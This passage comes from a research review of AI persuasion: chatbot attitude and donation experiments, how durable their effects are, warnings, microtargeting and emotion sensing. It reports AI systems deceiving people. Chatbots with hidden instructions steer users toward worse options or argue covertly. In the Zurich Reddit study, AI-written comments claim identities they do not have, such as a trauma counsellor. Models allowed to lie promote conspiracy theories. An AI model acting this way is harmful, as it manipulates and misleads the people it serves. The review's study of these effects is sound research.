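The results disagree with Hackenburg's on the value of information. Chen, Kalla and Le gave half the chatbots the instruction that had worked best in his earlier study, to rely on facts and evidence, and found no overall benefit. The instruction slightly helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. When another AI model rated the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no association with attitude change, while urging the person to take some concrete action had the strongest association. Attitude change could be the cause here, since a chatbot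 may suggest calling a senator only once the person already agrees. Both teams' findings could hold if modern models supply plenty of facts without being asked, and telling them to supply more leaves less room for other things that work, such as appeals to fairness.

### Asking for money

People can say in a survey that they have changed their minds without giving up any money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg's team gave participants a £1 bonus and measured how much of it they donated to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

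Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but the bigger difference was in the size of the gifts. Donors who had talked to the AI gave about 13 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

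This is stronger evidence than a rating, because the money was real. But giving away part of an unexpected pound that has only just arrived is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, so the results might have been different on a doorstep.

A later experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), found that donations were about the same whether participants discussed them with an AI adviser, discussed them with another person or received no advice. Participants still rated the AI as more convincing, more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human advisers. The most likely reason this result differs from the earlier one is the chatbot's goal. The chatbot that competed with AppcoUK aimed only to raise the gift, whereas an adviser that tends to agree with people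 may encourage generous people to give more but reassure reluctant people about giving less, leaving the average unchanged.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team invited all participants back for a follow-up that was not part of the preregistered plan. From the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

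Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. In Lin's American experiment, about a third of the original effect remained after a month, so most of the fading seems to happen early.

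The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift. This may not matter to a charity, which already has the first gift, but a political campaign would have to hold its conversations close to election day or repeat them. Nobody yet knows whether repeating them would sustain the effect.

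Participants in persuasion studies may say what they think the researchers want to hear, but they would have little reason to keep that up in a survey ten months later, so the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect real changes of mind. The same tendency could still account for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the conversation was about the view the chatbot was meant to change, but most conversations with chatbots are about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of it. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single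 conversation openly meant to persuade them.

The one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about 11 times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument, which moved them by 0.034. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points. The 21-point effect is close to the 20.3 points that Chen, Kalla and Le found on a similar question. It can't be compared directly with the 12.9 points in Hackenburg's experiments, because a two-answer question counts only whether people switch sides, not how far they move. If the three groups were about equal in size, an effect as small as 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

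The simplest explanation for the gap is that the topic seldom came up. If covert argument worked as well as open argument but only one user in ten mentioned the policy, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. Alternatively, most users may have encountered some covert argument and not been persuaded by it.

There is reason to expect users to disregard some covert persuasion. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't fit 37 claims into an answer about a mortgage, and a user who wants that answer may skim an aside about economic policy. Timing may also contribute, because the effect of an argument from the first week had seven weeks to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

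However, concealment does not in itself make an argument weak. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with 233 people, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Participants consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted participants' preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful.

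These participants had asked for advice on the decision the AI was trying to influence, and few of them probably had firm views on the fitness trackers. Neither was true in the eight-week experiment, where the chatbot opposed an opinion the user already held, and did so only when a topic came up. A hidden goal therefore seems to matter most when people bring the question to the chatbot themselves.

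### The captive audience

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had already made the same point, using the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people whose pay depends on receiving the message.

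A chatbot can win over a larger share of its audience than an advertisement does and still gain fewer supporters, if few people talk to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign contacts 10,000 people, 2% of them reply to its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over 20% of those who reply. The campaign gains 40 supporters. If 9,000 of the same 10,000 people instead saw an advertisement that won over 1% of its viewers, the campaign would gain 90.

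The advertisement in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment raised support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points, whereas Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on votes below one point. This suggests that surveys inflate effects. Views on a policy are easier to change than votes, but some of the difference probably arises because survey participants can't look away from the advertisement.

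People may also dislike being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain were less willing to take part when the outreach was openly persuasive. The drop was similar among Americans but fell just short of statistical significance. In both countries, people saw persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who worked on the voter experiments, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all "a high bar to clear".

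Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if the laboratory results carried over outside the lab, their effects should be visible by now, because any campaign or intelligence agency can use models that out-argue champion debaters. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, but warns that persuasion is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics or hacking.

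The shortage of attention is a problem for campaigns that approach strangers, but hundreds of millions of people already open a chatbot every week, and some of them ask it about politics. Someone who asks which party has the better housing policy already wants to read the answer, so whoever controls the chatbot doesn't need to hide an argument among recipes or pay anyone to read it. The captive audience also can't explain why AI beat the human experts, because both argued with the same kind of participants under the same rules. The AI's lead held up in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg's team examined, although none of those subgroups included people who would never join such a study.

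The lack of visible effects is also weaker evidence than it seems. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns in October 2026 as still experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Even if these messages changed some votes, nobody could detect this in an election result without comparing recipients with a randomly chosen group of voters who had not received them.

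So the two sides are partly describing different situations. The eight-week experiment is the best available evidence on unsolicited persuasion, and it suggests the effects are very small. The survey results may be more accurate for people who deliberately consult a chatbot on a political question, but none of these experiments measured how often people do that or how it affects their opinions.

### Warnings

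If a chatbot's arguments work partly because people take them as neutral information, a warning should weaken them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of warning on 1,500 British adults in July. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, built on a model from the GPT-5.6 family. These were policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in Hackenburg's earlier research. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same card, which also showed the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

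Opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the instructions on display. The label failed to reduce the shift because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of each group realised this, and nearly a third of the people who had seen no label falsely remembered one. Among those who had seen the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it afterwards, so the result cannot be explained by people missing it.

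Knowing that the partner is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in arguing with something they assumed could not be persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one and found no such increase, probably because almost nobody in their experiment mistook the chatbot for a person.

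The participants who read the instructions argued back more, judged the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They kept talking, and wrote slightly more messages than people without a label. It isn't clear which part of the card changed people's responses. All three groups already knew that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they had some idea of its persuasive aim. Much of the effect may have come from reading that the campaign had instructed its chatbot to conceal that aim. People may get used to such cards, and a dishonest campaign could write a false one.

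A warning can help even without inside knowledge of the chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences about AI models. These explained that the models can make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade, and may then present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the chatbot would take.

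| Experiment and warning | Change in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| 15 topics, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| 15 topics, warning plus the chatbot's side | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Orchinik and Rand converted the results for each topic and type of warning into percentages and found that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent on average. Pooling the results in points instead gave a smaller reduction of 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point shift among people without a warning, though that 8.42 figure is very uncertain. The general warning worked about as well as the specific one and did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall.

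In both experiments, the useful information was that the chatbot might have a motive, and people didn't need to learn anything about how AI works. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

That experiment also illustrates a drawback of warning people about a chatbot. They may resist it even when it is right, so a warning can protect a mistaken belief as well as a sound one. Restricting what the chatbot may say is more selective. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could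 raise belief in a theory substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information sharply reduced their power to promote the theories. But whoever writes the chatbot's instructions decides whether to include that one, and a campaign that wanted to mislead people would leave it out.

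## Does tailoring to the individual add persuasive force?

A chatbot can change a stranger's mind without knowing anything about them. Campaigns and advertisers hold a great deal of personal data, but experiments conflict on whether using it would change more minds. Information about the participant barely made the chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' reward-model study. Other researchers report a clear advantage for tailored messages, but they often compare them with messages tailored to somebody else, which are easy to beat.

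### What a fair test compares

Suppose a city wants more support for bicycle lanes and has two arguments, one about safety and one about cost. This invented table shows how many points each argument would move two equally large groups:

| Argument | Parents | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Cost | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A campaign that knows nothing about its audience should send everyone the safety argument, which produces an average shift of 6 points. Sending each group the argument that works better on it raises the average to 6.5 points, and sending each group the one that works worse lowers it to 4.5. Tailored messages therefore beat mismatched ones by 2 points but beat the best single message by only half a point.

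The campaign gains even that half-point only if the two groups respond best to different arguments and it correctly identifies which group each person is in. If it gets the group wrong a third of the time, the average falls to about 5.8, and it would do better to send everyone the safety argument.

In a fair test, the same AI model argues for the same position with and without information about the recipient. Ideally, a third group reads messages tailored to the wrong person. If those messages persuade as well as correctly tailored ones, any effect of tailoring must come from some other change in the writing rather than the fit between message and reader.

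### Ads matched to personality

The case for a large effect starts with *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). Its seven small studies, with 1,788 people, tested messages that ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote for different personalities and values. In one study, people compared an iPhone ad written for someone extraverted and enthusiastic with one written for someone reserved and quiet. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the ad written for an extravert. The pattern held in a repeat of the study in which the researchers told people that an AI had tailored the ads. Across the seven studies, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

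Most of these comparisons set matched messages against mismatched ones. Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on their most pronounced trait. People who saw the tailored Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one first. Comparing each person's answers to the tailored and generic Rome ads gave a smaller gap of $58. Neither comparison showed a clear benefit from tailoring the sneaker ad.

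Nobody paid for a trip, so these amounts are only stated intentions. In a preregistered study that showed each person one version of an ad, matching improved ratings but had no detectable effect on the price people said they would pay. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results can't show whether matching makes a message more persuasive or mismatching makes it less so.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar but small advantage for political ads matched to the recipient's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings about such targeting did not remove the advantage.

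### An opponent who knows your background

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring in live debates. They randomly assigned 900 Americans to argue online for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some of the human and AI opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

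Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who debated an uninformed human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was the informed GPT-4 64.4 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.812 to 1. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The information did not detectably help human debaters, but they had little time to use it.

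These results alone don't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them is due to chance. Testing this requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04).

That figure was wrong. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives the correct value as 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. By the same conversion as before, the informed GPT-4 would win about 60 per cent of the contests in which one version was more persuasive, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent. The researchers now say the comparison, which rests on only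 150 debates of each kind, cannot establish that personalisation helps.

The debate format may also have favoured tailoring. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so its choice of arguments mattered more. The chatbots that beat champion debaters wrote much longer messages. A longer message can include several arguments, so there is less need to predict which one will suit the person.

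### Political messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran the full test with all three kinds of message. They collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people got a message based on one to nine of their own attributes, some a generic message, and some a message based on attributes they did not have. The table gives the shift in percentage points relative to people who read nothing:

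| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic messages did slightly better than the correctly tailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance. The reported P value implies a confidence interval from about 3.6 points in favour of generic messages to just under 1 point in favour of tailored ones, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely.

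In the NATO results, the generic message beat both the correctly and the wrongly tailored messages. Correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, so targeting would have appeared to have a strong effect if the experiment had included only those two groups.

Giving GPT-4 more information did not help either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have relied on stereotypes, for example by writing to every Democrat as if they held the most common Democratic view.

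Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring in two further experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4's messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points whether or not they were tailored, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. The researchers also compared the texts and found that tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments. In the bicycle-lane example, this would be like giving both groups the safety argument in different words, without the benefit of choosing between arguments.

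Before these studies, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeting without AI-written text. They tried out existing political ads on a sample of people, then used machine learning to choose which ad to show to whom. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's summary, targeting had a significant advantage, but it depended on the issue. MIT News reports that choosing by one attribute worked as well as choosing by several. In a second experiment, targeting clearly beat untested ads but did no better than showing everyone a single pretested ad, according to a passage from the study quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In that experiment, testing the ads would therefore have given a campaign the full benefit without data on individual voters.

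### Why the studies disagree

Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked together on the personality studies, objected to Hackenburg and Margetts's conclusions in a published letter. They argued that simple demographic facts are a poor basis for tailoring compared with detailed psychological information, so the null result was unsurprising. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that facts such as age and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but not personality scores. They accepted that GPT-4 had tailored its messages only slightly, and that a richer profile or a better model might still produce an advantage.

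*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a 2026 review by Teeny and Matz, sets out a framework for classifying such experiments by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring, and how the message reaches the person. The Rome ads, for instance, used a personality questionnaire, one trait and a single text, while the GPT-4 debates used a demographic survey, six facts and a live exchange.

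The framework also identifies combinations that few researchers have tried, such as tailoring to several personality traits at once. When Matz and colleagues attempted this, ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message for the whole person, though a newer model might do better.

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of the review, says existing research generally finds that individualised messages do better than generic ones. The political experiments don't fit that summary. Teeny thinks AI is currently more useful for choosing whom to target with an ad than for personalising the message.

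The type of information explains some of the disagreement, but the outcome measured probably matters too. Someone can find an ad appealing without changing their mind or spending any money. Matz and colleagues mostly measured ratings, and found less consistent effects on stated spending. Hackenburg and Margetts measured agreement with a policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy during conversations about charity, but didn't consistently change their donations.

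Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the three kinds of message with real donations. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each person read six short appeals for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the other half. Wrongly tailored appeals were aimed at the reader's opposite, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see one written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Wrong tailoring reduced donations in the first experiment, and correct tailoring increased them in the second. Because people had only ten cents to divide, neither experiment shows whether tailoring would increase an ordinary donation.

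The subject of the message may matter as well. A weekend in Rome can mean museums for one person and nightlife for another, so the best ad depends on the reader. Arguments for sanctions on China may leave less room for tailoring, if most people find the same ones convincing. That would explain why results are stronger for holidays than for politics, but checking it would require tests that use the same model and measure the same outcome in both fields. Such tests are scarce. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments on AI persuasion use only generic messages.

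### Personalised video on WhatsApp

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested tailoring on customers who had not signed up for a study. Working with an Indian retailer of environmentally friendly products, they randomly assigned 21,328 of its existing customers to receive one of three ads on WhatsApp: a personalised AI video, a personalised image with text, or a generic video.

In the AI video, a digital copy of the brand's ambassador addressed the customer by name and delivered a message based on their purchase history. Someone who had bought washing-up liquid, for example, might hear about a new range of cleaning sheets. The marketing team controlled the scripts, and the AI matched the ambassador's voice and face to each script.

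A personalised video ad had a click-through rate 6.5 percentage points higher than a generic video and 9.4 points higher than a personalised image, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025). The generic video therefore beat the personalised image by 2.9 points, which suggests that video mattered more than tailoring in this test.

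Kapoor and Kumar measured engagement by clicks, so the gains do not show whether customers bought more. No one received a video made for a different customer, so the extra clicks could have come from the product suggestion, from customers' surprise at hearing their own names, or from both. Zaino points out in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* that the novelty may wear off as such videos become common, and each customer in the experiment received only one ad.

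Kapoor and Kumar put the one-time cost of hiring a celebrity and building a digital copy at about $120,000, and the total for 100,000 personalised videos at $220,000, so each video adds about $1. If tailoring produces 6.5 extra clicks per 100 videos, each extra click costs about $15 before delivery charges. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the resulting sales, so it could be profitable for a company selling insurance but not for one selling washing-up liquid.

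*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) describes three field experiments in which a video game company sent AI-revised or personalised emails to over a million users. Both approaches improved short-term results, but their longer-term effects on customer retention varied.

Companies are already using tailored ads without waiting for better evidence. *Explaining hyper-personalization* (Rijo, 2026) describes an Amazon system for Prime Video that changes an ad's picture, headline and button according to how close the viewer seems to be to buying. Amazon reports that similar ads elsewhere earned 7.2 per cent more for each dollar spent, but it had published no results for the Prime Video version by October 2026. Neither that figure nor the test of Kuaishou's generated videos isolates the effect of tailoring.

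### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored arguments on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,500 comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them.

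*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions of the system. One wrote generic replies. Another used AI models to infer a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, then tailored its replies. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, had an AI judge choose the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay.

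The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The study's leader received a formal warning, and the preprint is no longer public.

Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used another AI model to classify 1,532 of them. They found that 67.2 per cent either referred to someone's identity or claimed an identity for the writer. In 42.9 per cent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which the AI could not have had, and about 75 per cent cited outside sources.

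These figures do not measure how much tailoring took place. Jaidka and Ahmed classed 46.1 per cent of comments as "identity targeting", which they defined as references to the other person's characteristics. Yet their examples include remarks about teenagers and American tourists, who were the topic of discussion and may not have been the people being persuaded. A comment can also be tailored without mentioning the reader's identity, as Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 to do.

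The invented identities also make it hard to tell why a comment changed someone's mind. The argument might have suited them, or they might have believed it came from a trauma counsellor. Laboratory participants who know they are talking to an AI would have no reason to believe they were talking to a counsellor.

The experiment compared generic with personalised replies, but its unpublished results are weak evidence. The released comments are not labelled by version, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers could tell if the accounts that replied belonged to people or to other bots. Even with perfect records, the comparison would be imprecise. If each version produced about 510 comments and 15 per cent of them earned deltas (an invented rate), the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about ±4.4 percentage points,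 enough to hide a modest benefit from tailoring.

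## What do bodily signals reveal about a viewer?

Tailored messages depend on what the sender already knew about someone, while a sensor could show how the person reacts as they watch. In the earlier example, Marta's headset recorded her glances at a repair stand but not whether she wanted one. Other bodily signals, such as heart rate or brain activity, are just as ambiguous and are poor guides to what one person feels at one moment. Group averages can be more useful, and a few small studies have used them to forecast how thousands of other people would respond.

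### What each sensor measures

Most of the delays and confounding factors in this table come from Wei's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*. The delay for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a kind of brain scan, comes from *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026).

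| Signal | What the sensor records | Typical delay | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and pupil size | direction of the eyes, width of the pupils | 0.2–0.6 seconds | lighting |
| Skin conductance | how easily a tiny current crosses the skin | 1–5 seconds | temperature, movement |
| Heart-rate variability | variation in the time between beats | 10 seconds to 1 minute | breathing, posture |
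| Face and voice | muscle movements, pitch, loudness | 0.3–1 second | hiding one's feelings, social context |
| EEG | voltages on the scalp | 0.1–1 second | movement, muscle activity |
| fMRI | oxygen in the brain's blood | about 5 seconds to the peak | head movement |

Gaze is the easiest signal to interpret, because it shows fairly directly what someone is looking at, though people stare at things that confuse them as well as things they like. Eye trackers usually shine infrared light at the eyes and film the reflections. Apple's Vision Pro headset does this so that people can select a button by looking at it. The camera can also measure the pupils, which widen when someone is excited or thinking hard and narrow in bright light. If a video cuts from a dark room to a snowfield, the viewer's pupils will shrink even if the scene is exciting.

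Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, and some Fitbit watches measure it. It indicates arousal, which is how activated the body is, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. In *Quantifying customer engagement*, Theuma (2025) showed adverts to 52 people while recording their skin conductance, gaze and heart rate. AI-generated adverts did best at capturing attention and raising arousal. A system that optimised for arousal would therefore have picked them, even though people found them less authentic than traditional adverts and responded to them less emotionally.

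Most smartwatches measure heart rate by shining light into the wrist and detecting the blood's pulse. Heart rate can change within seconds, but standing up changes it too. Heart-rate variability, which researchers use as a sign of workload or fatigue, takes longer to measure. If a viewer swipes every 15 seconds, a one-minute reading would cover four videos and could not show which one caused a change.

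Any phone can record a face and a voice. Face-analysis software often looks for "action units", which are standardised muscle movements such as raising the cheeks or lowering the brow. Voice analysis uses features such as pitch and loudness, so it cannot be used when someone scrolls in silence.

EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Companies such as Emotiv and Muse sell EEG headsets to consumers. Wei used an Emotiv model with 14 electrodes, which needed damp felt pads and good contact through the hair. EEG can follow changes over thousandths of a second, but the sensors also pick up voltages from a clenched jaw. Emotiv's software uses a secret formula to convert the recordings into scores for states such as excitement and stress.

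fMRI detects the extra oxygen-rich blood that flows to active parts of the brain. It can locate activity deep inside the brain, which EEG does poorly, but it requires a person to lie still in a large scanner. No consumer device can do this.

### One signal, many causes

A viewer's skin conductance may rise during a video because she is delighted or frightened, or because the room is warm. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that no bodily measurement, or combination of measurements, reliably identified a particular emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Single experiments often find a pattern of bodily changes that distinguishes one emotion from another, but these patterns tend to differ between experiments, even with the same methods and similar participants.

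More sensors can rule out some explanations, as a thermometer would for the warm room. But even a fairly accurate detector will often be wrong if the reaction it looks for is rare. Suppose an app tries to detect delight. It notices 80 per cent of the occasions when a viewer is delighted, and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the others. If Marta watches 1,000 videos and 50 of them delight her, the share of alarms that are correct is:

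(0.80 × 50) / (0.80 × 50 + 0.10 × 950) = 40 / 135, or about 30 per cent

Seven in ten alarms are therefore false. The company could still truthfully advertise its detector as 89.5 per cent accurate, because it classifies 895 of the 1,000 videos correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95 per cent accurate. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would still leave more than half the alarms false.

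The same detector can be much more useful for comparing videos. Suppose video A delights 20 per cent of viewers and video B delights 5 per cent. If 1,000 people watch each, the detector will raise about 240 alarms for A and 135 for B, so the company can tell which video delighted more people without knowing which viewers they were.

This works only if both videos cause false alarms at the same rate. If B contains sudden loud noises that trigger the detector in 25 per cent of viewers who are not delighted, B will produce about 278 alarms and appear better. Testing more viewers would not correct this error.

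### Reading emotions from faces

Face-reading software has to recognise a facial movement and then work out what it means. It recognises movements fairly well. Barrett and colleagues report that software agreed with expert human coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest between 38 programs on everyday pictures, accuracy was below 83 per cent. Programs have probably improved since then, but recognising movements more accurately does not solve the problem of working out what they mean.

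Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that people smile when happy or scowl when angry reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. They cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face in only 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and the figure varied by emotion from 11 to 35 per cent. The correlation between the strength of the expression and that of the emotion was 0.31.

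People also make these faces for other reasons. Someone may scowl in concentration or deliberately smile when unhappy, even with the eye-wrinkling smile that supposedly can't be faked. Most of the studies did not report how often an expression appeared without the emotion (the false-alarm rate in the delight example). Without that figure, nobody can calculate how often a face-reading system would be wrong. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, the reviewers concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

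*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later paper from the team that did the 76-study analysis, reported similar results. On average, the complete expected expression accompanied an emotion in 13% of cases, or 23% when partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30.

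*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that these numbers support the opposite conclusion. It calculates that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

Both sides can be right because they judge the number by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are related. But the strength of an expression then accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the strength of the emotion (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09), which is too little to tell what one person feels from a single expression. Defenders of the common view could add that these studies mostly rely on people's own reports of what they feel, and that if those reports are inaccurate,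 the true relationship may be stronger than it appears.

Newer evidence supports the distinction between reading groups and reading individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotive videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, but individual expressions varied widely, and many were subtler in Japan. The average might be enough for a company testing a film trailer, but a system that adapted the trailer to one viewer would need the individual reading, which is much less reliable.

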